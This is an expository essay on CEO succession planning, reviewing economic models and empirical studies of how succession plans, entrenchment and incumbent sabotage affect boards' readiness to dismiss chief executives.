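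But if the successor becomes too weak, the board may bring in a better one from outside. The incumbent's ideal successor is therefore a mediocre one who is unlikely to get the top job but good enough to keep their current one. For the same reason, a leader on a fixed wage may mentor a weak successor. *The prince—or better no prince?*, which models royal succession, similarly shows that a named heir is a dangerous rival to a ruler but can also protect the ruler from other challengers.

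Sabotage can make the board slower to replace a weak successor, because the incumbent would undermine the next one too. This helps the incumbent keep the job. But sabotage can also make the board promote a good successor sooner, because waiting gives the incumbent more time to do damage. The incumbent is then dismissed earlier, although the sabotage was meant to prevent dismissal.

The finding that sabotage backfires depends on the unlikely assumption that the board can observe how much sabotage is taking place. Directors who saw only a successor's poor results might blame the successor. Geelen and Hajda calculate the board's best response to leaders who always sabotage, but do not solve for the full contest between the two sides. They note that constant sabotage is not always in the leader's interest. The 2026 version of the paper omits this extension.

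In the HR Policy Association's survey of 49 directors of large public companies, respondents said that a chief executive who resists succession planning can derail the development of internal candidates and undermine recruitment at senior levels. A busy chief executive who never gets round to mentoring anyone would cause some of the same harm without intending to.

The remedy is also disputed. Succession advisers want directors to get to know internal candidates themselves. Friebel and Raith (2004), in *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, start from the same fear, that managers will recruit weak subordinates to protect themselves, but show that routing all communication through the manager can help. A subordinate who cannot reach the top directly is less of a threat, so the manager has less reason to avoid hiring a good one. A board may therefore face a trade-off, because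 it learns more about candidates by talking to them directly but may give the chief executive a reason to recruit weaker ones.

### When leaders make themselves hard to replace

A chief executive can also stay in office by making the company depend on them. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, describe a manager who spends the company's money on projects that they can run better than anyone else. The resulting advantage over a replacement is

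(a − a′) × B(I)

where a and a′ are the abilities of the manager and the best alternative in this line of business, and B(I) is the profit per unit of ability from an investment of I. The more the company invests, the larger the gap becomes.

In an invented example, a railway boss can either upgrade the track or pay a dividend. The upgrade costs 100 and will earn 95 under the present boss but 75 under anyone else, so shareholders would be 5 better off with the dividend. Once the company has spent the money and cannot recover it, dismissing the boss would reduce future earnings by 20. The board is then right to keep the person who made the bad investment, and the boss can use that to demand higher pay or more freedom.

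Personal loyalties can have the same effect. Shleifer and Vishny mention Steven Spielberg's threat to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. They also describe a secretary who files in a way nobody else can follow.

Geelen and Hajda call their sabotage model the "flip side" of Shleifer and Vishny's, in which the incumbent makes specialised investments that raise their own value relative to a replacement's. A saboteur makes the replacement worse instead. In Geelen and Hajda's model the incumbent cannot harm outside candidates, so the board can regain its freedom to dismiss by searching outside the firm. Specialised investment handicaps outsiders as well as insiders. To offset it, the board would need a successor who had learned to run that particular business, and the incumbent could be the only person able to teach them.

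Share ownership restrains the leader in both models because the leader bears part of the loss. Shleifer and Vishny also suggest limiting investment budgets and granting generous severance pay, so that managers feel less need to entrench themselves. But severance pay also raises K, which makes the board slower to dismiss the leader. The theory is hard to test because, as Shleifer and Vishny concede, it would be extremely hard to rule out the simpler explanation that managers build empires because they enjoy running them.

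### How much depends on the assumptions

In Geelen and Hajda's model, the board maximises shareholder value, but K, the cost of changing leader, can include costs that only the board perceives, such as those that arise when directors are too close to the chief executive. This undermines their claim that a missing succession plan need not be a failure of governance. Suppose a change of leader costs the company 0.4 and the directors' dislike of confrontation is equivalent to another 2.1. The board behaves exactly as if the company's cost were 2.5, and delay looks optimal, but shareholders would be better off if the directors overcame their dislike. Outside observers see only that there is no successor, so they cannot tell whether the company's cost is high or the directors are avoiding confrontation.

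Celentano and Mello distinguish the two kinds of cost and report evidence on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that succession plans benefit companies. If they are right, having no plan may be rational for the directors but is not good for the company.

Assuming that ability is either high or low also means that a bad leader can do no worse than an interim. And it means that a board can rate someone very highly only if it is almost certain about them, but real directors can think very well of a candidate they hardly know. Hermalin instead lets ability follow a normal distribution, which separates the estimate from its precision, and still finds that boards monitor less when they rate their leader highly. This suggests that the fragility result doesn't depend on the two-type assumption, although Hermalin's directors monitor the leader, not the successor.

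Ability is also fixed in the basic model. If successors improve with experience, a company has reason to employ one even if the board learns nothing about that person's ability. If a shock forces a change of strategy, the executives the board has spent years assessing may no longer suit the job, and it may need an outsider even when searches are free.

Finally, the model assumes that all outside candidates have the same known chance of being able. Geelen and Hajda show that their main results survive if candidates vary and the board discovers how promising each one is only by searching. The results change more if the board can study outsiders over time, such as a competitor's head of operations. It could then hire a promising one early as its successor, even if it expected to learn nothing more about that person afterwards. This may be closer to how large companies hire, since Jenter and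 Cziraki found that boards were already familiar with more than 90% of their new chief executives. A board with no designated successor may therefore still know several people who could do the job, so the lack of an official heir is a poor measure of whether it is in a position to dismiss its leader.

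## Estimates of how far a succession plan raises the firing rate

Directors seldom explain why they keep a chief executive, but economists can estimate the costs that deter them from dismissing one. They use structural estimation, which starts with a mathematical model of the board's decision, much like the rule given earlier. They choose trial values for the costs, simulate many boards, and adjust the values until the simulated boards dismiss leaders about as often as real ones do, and after similar falls in profit. The values that produce the closest match are the estimates.

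### How much holds boards back

Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimated that the average board behaves as if replacing its leader would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Most of this is what Taylor calls entrenchment, the directors' personal cost of replacing the leader, rather than a real cost to shareholders.

The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) describes how Taylor estimated what holds boards back from firing chief executives. He collected departures at large US companies from 1970 to 2006, used Wall Street Journal stories to decide which were dismissals, and found that boards fired about 2% of chief executives a year. In his model, boards without entrenchment would fire 13%. To bring the rate down to 2%, he had to assume that boards treated a dismissal as costing about $1.3 billion. Severance, search fees and disruption accounted for $300 million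 of that, leaving $1 billion for entrenchment. Both totals are far above the $200 million in the abstract of Taylor's paper, which is a minimum. The dollar values are therefore much less certain than the conclusion that something large holds boards back.

Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, fitted a similar model to North American companies from the mid-1990s to 2019, and also concluded that boards dismiss too few leaders. At the median company, a chief executive at the 95th percentile of ability brings in $155 million a year more than one at the 5th. But about 40% of the initial uncertainty about a leader's ability remains after 15 years in the job, so the firing rate is low partly because boards don't know how able their leaders are.

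Entrenchment may also have benefits that these estimates leave out. Taylor points out that shareholders might accept a board friendly to the chief executive because it helps them recruit someone talented for the job.

### What a succession plan changes

Celentano and Mello added succession plans to Taylor's model and fitted it to their sample of S&P 1500 companies. They searched company filings for phrases such as "succession planning" near a mention of the chief executive, and treated the first such disclosure under each leader as the adoption of a plan. By this measure, a plan was in place in 34% of company-years.

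The model has 12 unknown values, chosen to match 25 patterns in the data. The fall in profits when a board dismisses its leader mainly determines the estimate of the replacement cost. The low firing rate mainly determines the estimate of directors' personal cost of firing a leader, and the low adoption rate determines the estimate of their personal cost of adopting a plan.

Celentano and Mello estimate that replacing a chief executive costs the median company $55 million, or 2.6% of assets. Directors behave as if firing the chief executive would cost another $132 million and adopting a succession plan would cost $84 million. A plan saves about a third of the replacement cost if the board uses it. It also makes the board's initial estimate of the prepared insider's ability 25% more accurate than its estimate of an outsider's.

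Celentano and Mello then changed the rules in their simulation.

| Simulated companies | Chief executives fired per year | Change in shareholder value |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 2.9% | – |
| Every company always has a plan | 4.2% | +3.1% |
| Every company always has a plan and must promote an insider | 4.9% | +2.7% |
| Plans give no information about candidates | 2.3% | −3.6% |
| Plans save no replacement costs | 2.2% | −2.1% |

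A permanent plan at every company would therefore lead to about 13 more dismissals a year per 1,000 companies. Taylor's model is different, but removing entrenchment in it leads to about 110 more.

The table also shows that a higher firing rate is not always better. Boards that have to promote an insider fire more leaders than boards with a free choice, but their shareholders gain less, because sometimes no insider is good enough.

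The rise from 2.9% to 4.2% understates the difference between having a plan and having none, because about a third of the companies in the starting position already have one. If companies with plans fired 4.2% of their leaders a year, the others would have to fire about 2.2% for the average to be 2.9%. On this rough calculation, a plan nearly doubles the firing rate.

### A worked example

Suppose the board of the median company believes that a successor would be worth $170 million more than the incumbent. Without a plan, replacing the incumbent would cost the company $55 million and the directors the equivalent of $132 million. The total of $187 million is more than the gain, so the board keeps the incumbent. If the board has a plan and promotes the insider it prepared, the company saves about $18 million, which lowers the total to $169 million, and the board replaces the incumbent.

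This is a simplification. It leaves out what the board learns from the plan, and it counts only the first year of damage to profits. In Celentano and Mello's model, about 77% of a shortfall in one year's profits carries over into the next, and the board values each future year at 90% of the one before. The total damage is therefore larger than the first year's by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.77) ≈ 3.3

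The directors' personal cost occurs only once, so it does not grow in the same way.

| Median company, $ million | First year only | All years |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | 55 | 180 |
| Directors' personal cost | 132 | 132 |
| Total without a plan | 187 | 312 |
| Saving if the board uses a plan | 18 | 59 |
| Total with a plan | 169 | 253 |

Counting all years reduces the directors' personal share of the total cost from 71% in the first column to 42% in the second, so it is no longer the larger cost. The saving from a plan rises from about 10% of the total to 19%. A board that counted all years would keep the incumbent in this example even if it had a plan, because the successor would have to be worth at least $253 million more.

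The $84 million cost of adopting a plan does not affect the decision to dismiss, because the directors have already borne it by then. But the cost exceeds the saving in either column, and the saving comes only if the leader leaves and the board promotes the prepared insider. The saving alone would not persuade directors to adopt a plan.

### Profits around a dismissal

The estimated saving depends on how profits behaved when real boards dismissed their leaders. Celentano and Mello measured each company's return on assets against its industry's average. In the year of a dismissal, companies with a succession plan were about 2 percentage points below average, and companies without one were about 5 points below. Profits stayed significantly below average for one more year at companies with a plan, and for five more years at companies without one.

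About two of the three points separating the groups were already present a year before the dismissal. Celentano and Mello interpret this as a sign of readiness, since a board with candidates ready can act before profits have fallen far. But the same gap would appear if better-run companies were more likely to adopt plans. The companies with plans were also more than twice as large on average. Celentano and Mello warn that their comparisons do not test causation, because unobserved factors may influence both planning and profits.

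The evidence that insiders cause less disruption is weaker. Among companies with a plan, profits fell by 1.5 points in the year of the dismissal if the board promoted an insider and by 2 points if it hired an outsider. The sample of 197 insiders and 107 outsiders was too small to establish a difference. Boards may also hire outsiders when a company is in worse shape.

A plan could also affect how readily the board dismisses the next leader, whom it knows better from the start. In Celentano and Mello's data, a 10-point fall in profitability raised the chance of dismissal by about 29% for insiders promoted under a plan, compared with 21% for leaders appointed without one. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it does not establish a higher turnover-performance sensitivity for the promoted insiders.

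### Firing rates as plans spread

The predicted rise in the firing rate to 4.2% follows from the estimated savings and the better information. The actual firing rates of companies with and without plans can serve as a check on this prediction, because they are not among the 25 patterns that the model had to match.

Estimates offer little support for the idea that a succession plan raises the firing rate. Celentano and Mello write that dismissals were more frequent at companies with a plan, but their counts are consistent with only a small difference. They list 304 dismissals at companies with a plan, or 2.5% of those company-years. This count seems to omit cases with no recorded successor, since the sample has 4,219 departures but only 3,448 new chief executives. Adjusting for the missing cases gives a dismissal rate of about 3.0% with a plan and 2.8% without one.

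The firing rate also stayed flat over time as succession plans became more common. Between 1999–2003 and 2014–2018, the share of company-years with a plan rose from 9% to 59%, while the share of chief executives fired each year went from 3.0% to 2.9%. If a plan nearly doubled the chance of dismissal, the firing rate should have risen by about one percentage point.

Plans may still have an effect. Some of the later disclosures may have been a formality. Plans may also have helped boards choose better leaders, which gave them less reason to dismiss anyone, as happens in Geelen and Hajda's simulations. And a plan stays in place until the leader departs, so many of the companies with plans may have had established leaders whose jobs were safe anyway.

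Celentano and Mello's own estimates account for the flat firing rate differently. When they fitted the model separately to the years before and after the SEC's 2009 bulletin, the personal cost of adopting a plan fell from 4.0% of assets to 1.8%, and plans became more effective. The personal cost of firing rose from 5.7% to 7.4%, though this increase is within the margin of error. Directors may have become more reluctant to fire people while becoming more willing to plan. But the model would also produce a higher personal cost of firing if plans were less useful than it assumes.

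### What the personal cost may include

Economists infer the directors' personal cost from dismissals that did not happen, so the estimate can include the effect of anything else that discourages dismissal and is missing from the model. Celentano and Mello acknowledge part of this problem, explaining that their estimate has to be particularly high to fit the low firing rate, given that some companies have succession plans that should make firing cheaper.

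In their model, a board can always hire an outsider of average expected ability at once, so the company never goes without a leader. Real boards may keep a poor chief executive because they fear a search would take a year or fail. In the model, this fear would appear as a personal cost, although the problem is the lack of a ready successor. The $132 million may therefore include some of the effect that a succession plan is supposed to remove.

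The estimates also differ on which boards are most reluctant to fire a leader. According to The Fiscal Times, Taylor found almost no entrenchment in the larger half of the S&P 500. Celentano and Mello, however, estimate a higher personal cost of firing at large companies than at small ones (6.3% of assets against 5.2%). They find that having many independent directors roughly halves this cost, while Lyman finds that the cost of replacing a leader is only about 15% higher when boards have little independence.

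Both explanations of the difference between large and small companies involve directors' reputations. Taylor suggests that directors of large companies are more willing to fire a failing leader because they have a higher public profile, while Celentano and Mello suggest that they are less willing because they have more reputation to lose.

### What dismissing a leader does to directors' reputations

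Shareholder votes give more direct evidence. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid, 2023) studied directors who sat on several boards, one of which had forced out its chief executive. When these directors next stood for re-election at their other companies, the share of votes withheld or cast against them rose by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%. This loss of support was larger than after a restatement of accounts or a shareholder lawsuit, and about half as large as after a bankruptcy.

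To test whether shareholders were just punishing directors for the company's poor results, von Meyerinck and colleagues compared companies that had dismissed their leader with others that had not but were equally likely to, judging by their performance and governance. The loss of votes associated with dismissal remained almost the same size. They also found no loss of votes after a chief executive's sudden death, which suggests that the loss is not explained by a change of leader distracting directors from their other boards. Keeping a failing leader therefore appears safer for a director's reputation than dismissing one.

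The penalty follows only some dismissals. Shareholders punished directors who had monitored the leader poorly, had acted only in reaction to events, or had no successor to appoint, but not for having hired the wrong person. In a 2021 draft, von Meyerinck and colleagues reported that directors lost votes only after departures without a successor in place. But a board with no successor may also have neglected other duties, and shareholders could be reacting to that neglect.

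If the missing successor does cause the penalty, a succession plan lowers the directors' personal cost of firing as well as the company's replacement cost. Celentano and Mello's model keeps the personal cost the same with or without a plan, so in that case their simulation would understate how much a plan raises the firing rate.

The votes show that a dismissal harms directors, but not that they would value the harm at anywhere near $132 million. A director who loses another 1.2 points of support typically still has more than 90%. In a 2025 summary of their research, von Meyerinck and colleagues report that directors involved in a dismissal are more likely to stop serving on boards altogether. Those who continue eventually replace most of the seats they lose, though often at smaller and less prestigious companies. The rest of the estimated personal cost would have to come from friendship,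 effort, indifference to shareholders or the model's omissions.

### Whether dismissals for poor performance are rare

All these models are meant to explain why boards fire only 2% or 3% of chief executives a year. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, argue that poor performance causes many more departures than that. They count a departure as performance-induced if it would not have happened had the company done well, without trying to classify it as forced or voluntary.

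Their simpler method assumes that departures at the best-performing tenth of companies have nothing to do with poor results. The departure rate there, B, serves as a baseline for all companies. If the rate at weaker companies is T, the chance of a performance-induced departure is

(T − B) / (1 − B)

In the worst-performing tenth, 18.7% of chief executives left each year, compared with 7.7% in the best tenth. If 7.7% would have left anyway, dividing the 11-point difference by the remaining 92.3% gives a performance-induced rate of about 12%.

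Across all companies, performance-induced departures averaged 4.4% a year, or 38% of all departures. The average was 6.4% a year, or 55% of all departures, under another method that allows for some such departures even at the best companies. Under the usual classification, boards forced out only 2.8% of leaders a year.

Celentano and Mello use the usual method of classifying departures as forced or voluntary, which relies on press reports, the timing of the announcement and the leader's age. This method tends to count departures near retirement age as voluntary. But Jenter and Lewellen found that departures classified as voluntary were twice as common at the worst-performing 5% of companies as at the best 5% (13.7% a year against 6.8%). They estimate that 41% of departures classified as voluntary were more likely than not performance-induced.

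If many departures after bad results were really dismissals, boards are less reluctant to fire than the models assume, and the models' estimate of the personal cost of firing is too high. But some chief executives resign or retire early without any pressure from the board. Departures have also been less closely tied to performance recently. In 2025, 14% of S&P 500 companies in the bottom quarter for shareholder returns changed their chief executive, compared with 12% of the rest, according to The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025).

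Jenter and Lewellen also question how the models represent learning. Taylor, Lyman, and Celentano and Mello all assume that a leader's ability at a given company never changes, so a bad year long ago should count as much as a bad year now. Real boards weighted performance from three years ago about a third as heavily as performance from one year ago, and mostly ignored anything older. One explanation is that a leader's fit with the company changes quickly. A successor's advantage would then fade too, so a smaller personal cost would be enough to explain why boards hold back from firing leaders.

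A chief executive who sees a capable successor in place may also resign before the board has to act. The usual classification could record this as a voluntary retirement, especially if the leader is over 60. A succession plan that made dismissal more credible could therefore lead more failing leaders to leave without raising the measured firing rate.

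## Companies with and without a ready successor compared

Researchers have found that companies with succession plans have fewer forced departures than companies without them. This seems to conflict with another finding, that the boards of companies with plans appear to respond more strongly to poor performance, as one would expect if readiness matters.

### Forced departures and interim appointments

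Cvijanović and colleagues studied 3,280 leadership changes at S&P 1500 companies, 906 of them forced, and classed 12.9% of the total as planned. They searched filings for keywords, much as Celentano and Mello did, and read the passages to confirm that they described a succession plan. A change counted as planned only if the company had disclosed the plan at least a year earlier and referred to it when describing the change.

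The one-year gap reduces the risk of including plans that boards wrote with a particular departure in mind. More than 70% of the companies with plans had adopted them at least three years before the change. But candidates' names never appear in the filings, so a board with a plan may still have had no successor ready.

Companies with plans were larger and older, and had more independent directors. Their chief executives had shorter tenures and owned fewer shares. To account for these differences, Cvijanović and colleagues used propensity-score matching. They estimated how likely each company was to have a plan, given its size, age, performance, board and chief executive. They then compared each planned change with up to five unplanned ones in the same industry and year, at companies with the closest estimated likelihood. The matched sample had 427 planned and 1,103 unplanned changes. Matching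 accounts only for characteristics the researchers could measure.

| When the chief executive changes | Share of all changes | Difference with a plan, all companies | Difference with a plan, matched companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The departure is forced | 28% | −6.6 points | −5.6 points |
| The successor is an interim | 20% | −7.1 points | −8.1 points |
| Other top executives leave within two years | 55% | −7.5 points | −10.0 points |

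The differences are in percentage points. In relative terms, a plan lowers the forced share by about a quarter. The result for interims is less clear than it looks. Without statistical adjustments, the share of interims was 18% with a plan and 20% without, a difference that could be chance. Cvijanović and colleagues also count anyone who lasted less than a year as an interim, which would include a permanent appointee who failed quickly.

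Boards promoted insiders in 78% of leadership changes, whether or not they had a succession plan. This fits poorly with Celentano and Mello's model, in which a plan saves money only if the board promotes the insider it has prepared.

### How the definition of a planned change affects the result

A company that announces an orderly retirement is likely to credit its succession plan. A board that fires its leader after a scandal may not mention its plan, and the change would count as unplanned even if the board had a plan. This way of classifying leadership changes could therefore make plans appear to prevent dismissals.

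The effect could be large. Between 2004 and 2010, 28.8% of companies disclosed a plan, but only 21.3% of leadership changes counted as planned. If companies with plans changed leaders as often as the rest, they made 288 of every 1,000 changes, and 75 of those did not count as planned. Even if plans made no difference, with 28% of departures forced both at companies with plans and at those without, a gap could appear. If 45% of the 75 uncounted changes were forced, the forced share would be 22% for changes counted as planned and 30% for the others. The actual unadjusted shares were 22% and 29%.

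This calculation shows only what is possible. Cvijanović and colleagues report that companies followed their plans in virtually all cases, which would leave few changes uncounted. Companies with plans may simply have changed leaders less often. But Celentano and Mello, who did not require companies to mention the plan when the leader left, found that dismissals were slightly more frequent at companies with plans. Counting every leadership change at companies with an existing plan would show how much the definition affects the results.

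Cvijanović and colleagues also adjusted their estimates for whether the departing leader stayed on in another role, such as chairman, which may have had the opposite effect. Leaders who stayed were about 24 percentage points less likely to have been forced out. If succession plans help boards arrange friendly departures, this adjustment hides part of what the plans do.

### Why fewer forced departures can go with a greater readiness to dismiss

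The 6.6-point difference is in the share of departures that were forced, so it leaves out companies that kept their leader. Turnover-performance sensitivity concerns a leader's yearly risk of dismissal, so it includes those companies. An example with invented numbers shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

| | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
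| Companies with a failing leader | 100 | 300 |
| Failing leaders dismissed | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that a failing leader is dismissed | 20% | 10% |
| Voluntary departures | 80 | 80 |
| Forced share of departures | 20% | 27% |

The boards with plans are twice as likely to dismiss a failing leader, but they have fewer failing leaders to dismiss.

Some evidence suggests that succession plans lead to better appointments. In the matched sample, chief executives appointed under a plan stayed about 11% longer than others. A long tenure can also mean that the board is protecting a weak leader, so Cvijanović and colleagues compared the same executives at different companies. They again found longer tenures at companies with plans, mainly when the previous leader had been forced out. But few people run more than one large company, so this result depends on an unusual group.

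Negotiated exits could also lower the share of departures classed as forced. The usual classification treats a retirement as voluntary if the company announces it at least six months ahead and the press reports no pressure. A board with a successor ready can privately tell the leader that it is prepared to dismiss them, then agree on a retirement date. In 2024 Intel's board told its chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, to retire or be removed, as von Meyerinck and colleagues recount. That ultimatum became public, so a researcher would class the departure as forced. If it had stayed private, a retirement with enough notice could have been classed as voluntary.

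The same classification can also err the other way. A board with a successor ready can replace, within weeks, a leader who is happy to retire, and the short notice makes the retirement look forced. It is unclear which error is more common.

Jenter and Lewellen's measure of performance-induced departures avoids this problem and also seems to detect pressure from boards and investors. Such departures became more common around scandals, activist campaigns and sales by large investors, while departures unrelated to performance did not. If succession plans help boards negotiate exits, the gap in departure rates between badly and well performing companies should be wider among companies with plans, even if few of the additional departures are officially forced.

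### The 2006 disclosure test

The evidence that succession plans raise turnover-performance sensitivity comes from a change in disclosure rules. From December 2006, the SEC required companies to disclose more about how they set executives' pay, including the performance measures and targets they used. Cvijanović and colleagues expected this information to make boards without a plan more willing to dismiss a poor performer. They expected less change at companies with plans, whose boards were already prepared.

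They estimated how strongly forced departures responded to performance in the three years before and after the change, separately for companies with and without plans. The estimates imply the following increases in a leader's yearly chance of being forced out.

| Performance | Companies | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share return 20 points worse than the market | With a plan | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
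| | Without a plan | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Return on assets 10 points lower, relative to the industry | With a plan | 6.6 points | 5.5 points |
| | Without a plan | About zero | 2.2 points |

Return on assets provides better evidence than share returns. Before the rule, poor profits substantially raised the risk of dismissal at companies with succession plans and had no measurable effect at those without. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For share returns, the difference before the rule is well within the margin of error, and after the rule, dismissals responded more strongly at companies without plans.

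The effect of the rule itself is much less certain. Sensitivity rose significantly at companies without plans and did not change significantly at companies with them. But the sample had only about a quarter as many companies with plans as without, so the estimate for companies with plans is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the changes in the two groups do not differ significantly on either measure of performance.

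The timing is also a problem, because the three years after the rule include the financial crisis, when profits collapsed for reasons beyond most leaders' control. The rule mainly gave new information to shareholders, since boards had approved the targets themselves. If boards without plans became readier to dismiss leaders, a likely reason is that shareholders put more pressure on them, which would have made doing nothing worse for directors personally. The change would then be weak evidence of whether a ready successor makes dismissal easier.

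### A possible replacement on the board

A disclosed succession plan is an indirect sign of readiness. Mobbs (2013), in *CEOs Under Fire*, looked instead at inside directors, executives who sit on their own company's board. Researchers often assume that the chief executive controls these directors because their careers depend on the chief executive. Mobbs focused on those who also held seats on other companies' boards, which suggests that their talents are in demand elsewhere.

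These directors were more likely than other inside directors to become chief executive. When a company had one on its board, forced turnover responded more strongly to accounting performance. This tests the effect of a ready successor more directly than a study of written plans does, because the candidate is a real person whom the other directors see at every meeting. The finding agrees with the stronger result from Cvijanović and colleagues, which also concerns accounting profits.

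Chief executives' pay also responded more strongly to share performance at companies with a ready successor. A leader with an obvious replacement may be less able to resist pay that depends on results. If so, a ready successor affects the leader's behaviour even when nobody is dismissed. But a demanding board might link pay to performance, dismiss poor performers and recruit strong insiders, without any of these causing the others.

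An inside director with seats on other companies' boards may also be unusually frank with fellow directors, because someone who could easily get another job has less reason to hide bad news. Dismissals would then respond more to performance because the directors knew more about the incumbent, even if they never considered the insider for the job. Who takes over could help distinguish the explanations. If the insider matters mainly as a replacement, the stronger link between performance and dismissal should come largely from cases in which that person becomes the next leader.

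Causation could also run in reverse, because a board that wants to replace its leader may first give the likely successor a seat. Mobbs reports that the results persist when he accounts for how companies select talented inside directors. Such corrections usually estimate which companies would appoint such a person, then adjust for unobserved factors that might affect both the appointment and the dismissal. They work well only if some factor influences the appointment but has no direct effect on dismissal, such as the number of nearby companies looking for directors. Without such a factor, a board's private intention to replace its leader is very hard to remove from the comparison.

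### Whether planning pays at every company

McConnell and Qi (2022), in *Does CEO Succession Planning (Disclosure) Create Shareholder Value?*, examined the annual voting materials of 7,950 US companies from 1998 to 2016. They separated companies that gave succession planning a section with its own heading from those that mentioned it in passing. Some of the passing mentions found by their keyword search were irrelevant. Servidyne, for example, used the phrase only because one of its directors ran a consultancy that advised on succession.

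When companies first described their succession planning in depth, their shares rose an average of 0.55% more than expected over three days. Passing mentions had no measurable effect. But companies may describe their planning in depth only if they expect to benefit from it, so the rise does not show that other companies would gain by doing the same.

McConnell and Qi studied how share prices reacted to a 2009 SEC bulletin that made it harder for companies to keep shareholder proposals on succession off the ballot. In the three days around its publication, relative to expectations, shares in 189 companies that had already described their succession planning in depth rose 0.26%, while shares in 1,935 companies that had never mentioned it fell 1.34%. McConnell and Qi infer that investors expected the bulletin to push some companies into planning that would cost more than it was worth.

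Later disclosures fit this interpretation. Among companies that first disclosed succession planning in their next voting materials, those whose shares had fallen around the bulletin lost another 0.2% on average, while those whose shares had risen gained 0.76%.

McConnell and Qi then compared the companies that had voluntarily described their planning with the non-disclosing companies whose shares had fallen. The voluntary planners were larger, had more lines of business, and had steadier share prices and slower sales growth. McConnell and Qi conclude that planning adds value at large, complex and stable companies and reduces it at small, simple and volatile ones. The estimated amounts are modest, with a median gain of between $1.1 million and $8.6 million and a median loss of $11.2 million.

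The conclusion about size is indirect, because it assumes that companies which planned voluntarily were right to do so, and that shares in the others fell because of the bulletin. Any other news that hurt smaller companies during those three days could have produced the same pattern. The bulletin also dealt with proposals about risk, but McConnell and Qi ruled these out as the cause of the difference between the groups. When the SEC had proposed new disclosures about risk that July, shares in both groups fell by the same amount.

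*A Model of CEO Succession Planning as a Risky Investment* (2025) lists plausible ways that planning could harm a company: it takes up the board's and chief executive's attention, creates conflict between them, and disrupts other parts of the organisation. A small company also has fewer senior people to assess. Planning may still make dismissal more credible even if it lowers share value, but for a small company that gain may not justify the loss.

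McConnell and Qi also criticise studies, such as that of Cvijanović and colleagues, that start from departures and then check whether the company had a plan. Such studies count the benefit of a plan when the leader leaves, but not the cost of maintaining it until then. When a chief executive departed, shares fell 0.38% at companies that had described their planning in depth and 0.64% at companies that had never mentioned it. Planning also appeared to reduce the fall at companies whose shares had dropped around the time of the bulletin, although that comparison covers only 93 departures.

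### Heirs apparent

Many companies prepare for succession by appointing a president or chief operating officer who is expected to take over. *Organizational Complexity and Succession Planning* (Naveen, 2006) counted a company as having a succession plan if someone younger than the chief executive held such a post. Larger and more diversified companies were more likely to groom an heir. Naveen attributes this to the longer time an outsider would need to learn how a complicated company works. Industry also mattered, since a board can more easily hire a rival's executive who already knows the business when companies in the industry closely resemble one another.

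Naveen found that companies with heirs had more internal promotions, more voluntary successions and fewer forced ones. But when Cvijanović and colleagues included both heirs and disclosed succession plans in their estimates, having an heir made no measurable difference to the share of successions that were forced.

Planned retirements could explain Naveen's result. If a leader of 62 agrees to retire at 65, the board may appoint an heir to prepare for the handover. The departure would be voluntary even without an heir, so the heir does not prevent a dismissal. A board that has just hired a leader of 50 has less reason to name an heir, and if it loses confidence in that leader, it will have to dismiss them.

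An heir may also leave before the job becomes vacant. In *So close and yet so far*, Cannella and Shen (2001) studied whether heirs apparent were promoted or left the company, and proposed that the outcome depended partly on the balance of power between the incumbent and the outside directors. McConnell and Qi cite a later finding by the same researchers that two-thirds of anointed successors left before taking office.

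Comparisons between companies with and without a ready successor are hard to interpret because companies may lack one for different reasons. A powerful leader may have driven the likely successor away, or the board may have let that person go for poor performance.

### Whether plans lead to dismissals or the reverse

A board that is losing confidence in its leader may write a succession plan before acting. The plan would then come before the dismissal without having made the board any readier to dismiss, and a comparison between companies would overstate the plan's effect. The one-year gap that Cvijanović and colleagues required offers some protection, but directors can be unhappy with a leader for much longer.

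McConnell and Qi found little sign that succession plans generally signal a coming dismissal. Departures came an average of 31 months after a company first described its planning in depth. The share price response to the disclosure was about the same when the departure came at least five years later, so investors probably did not read the disclosures as notice of a departure. Leaders also stayed longer at companies with plans, the opposite of what one would expect if boards usually wrote plans to dismiss someone.

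These findings concern typical companies, however, and dismissals are rare. In the 2006 test, the companies with succession plans contributed about 2,200 company-years. If boards forced out 3% of leaders a year, that would be about 65 dismissals. A dozen boards that adopted a plan because they were already dissatisfied with their leader could noticeably change the estimated sensitivity.

Independent directors may also be more likely both to write succession plans and to dismiss poor performers. Matching companies by their share of independent directors only partly removes this effect, because a formally independent director can still be loyal to the chief executive. McConnell and Qi found that companies that seemed likely to benefit from planning but did none had fewer independent directors, longer-serving leaders and stronger provisions protecting management. At such companies, the incumbent's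 power could explain both why there is no plan and why the leader has not been dismissed.

Boards with a credible candidate probably respond sooner to poor profits. The accounting results behind this come from two studies that measured readiness differently, and Mobbs's result held after a correction for selection. But neither study shows how much of the response comes from having a candidate rather than a better board. The lower share of forced departures is weaker evidence about readiness in either direction, because it could result from how a planned change is defined, from planned retirements or from negotiated exits.

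### What would settle the question

Economists could not study succession planning by comparing companies where a shareholder proposal narrowly passed with companies where one narrowly failed, as they often do with other corporate rules. McConnell and Qi report that shareholders of S&P 1500 companies made only 25 proposals for more disclosure of succession planning from 1998 to 2013, and that every one that reached a vote lost heavily.

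A better test would use companies that lost their heir by chance, because the heir died, fell seriously ill, or joined a competitor whose own chief executive had just died. Researchers could compare these companies with similar ones that kept their heirs, counting all chief executive departures after poor results, forced or not. They would also need to compare them with companies that lost an equally senior executive who was not the heir, because any such loss is disruptive. If readiness matters, fewer failing leaders should leave after the heir is lost, and the rate should recover once the board has a new candidate.

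Finding enough cases is difficult. If losing an heir halved performance-induced departures in the worst-performing tenth of companies, their yearly departure rate would fall from Jenter and Lewellen's 18.7% to about 13%. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 700 company-years with an heir and 700 without. Since only a tenth of companies are in this group in any year, getting the 700 without an heir would take about 7,000 accidental losses if each provided one year of data.

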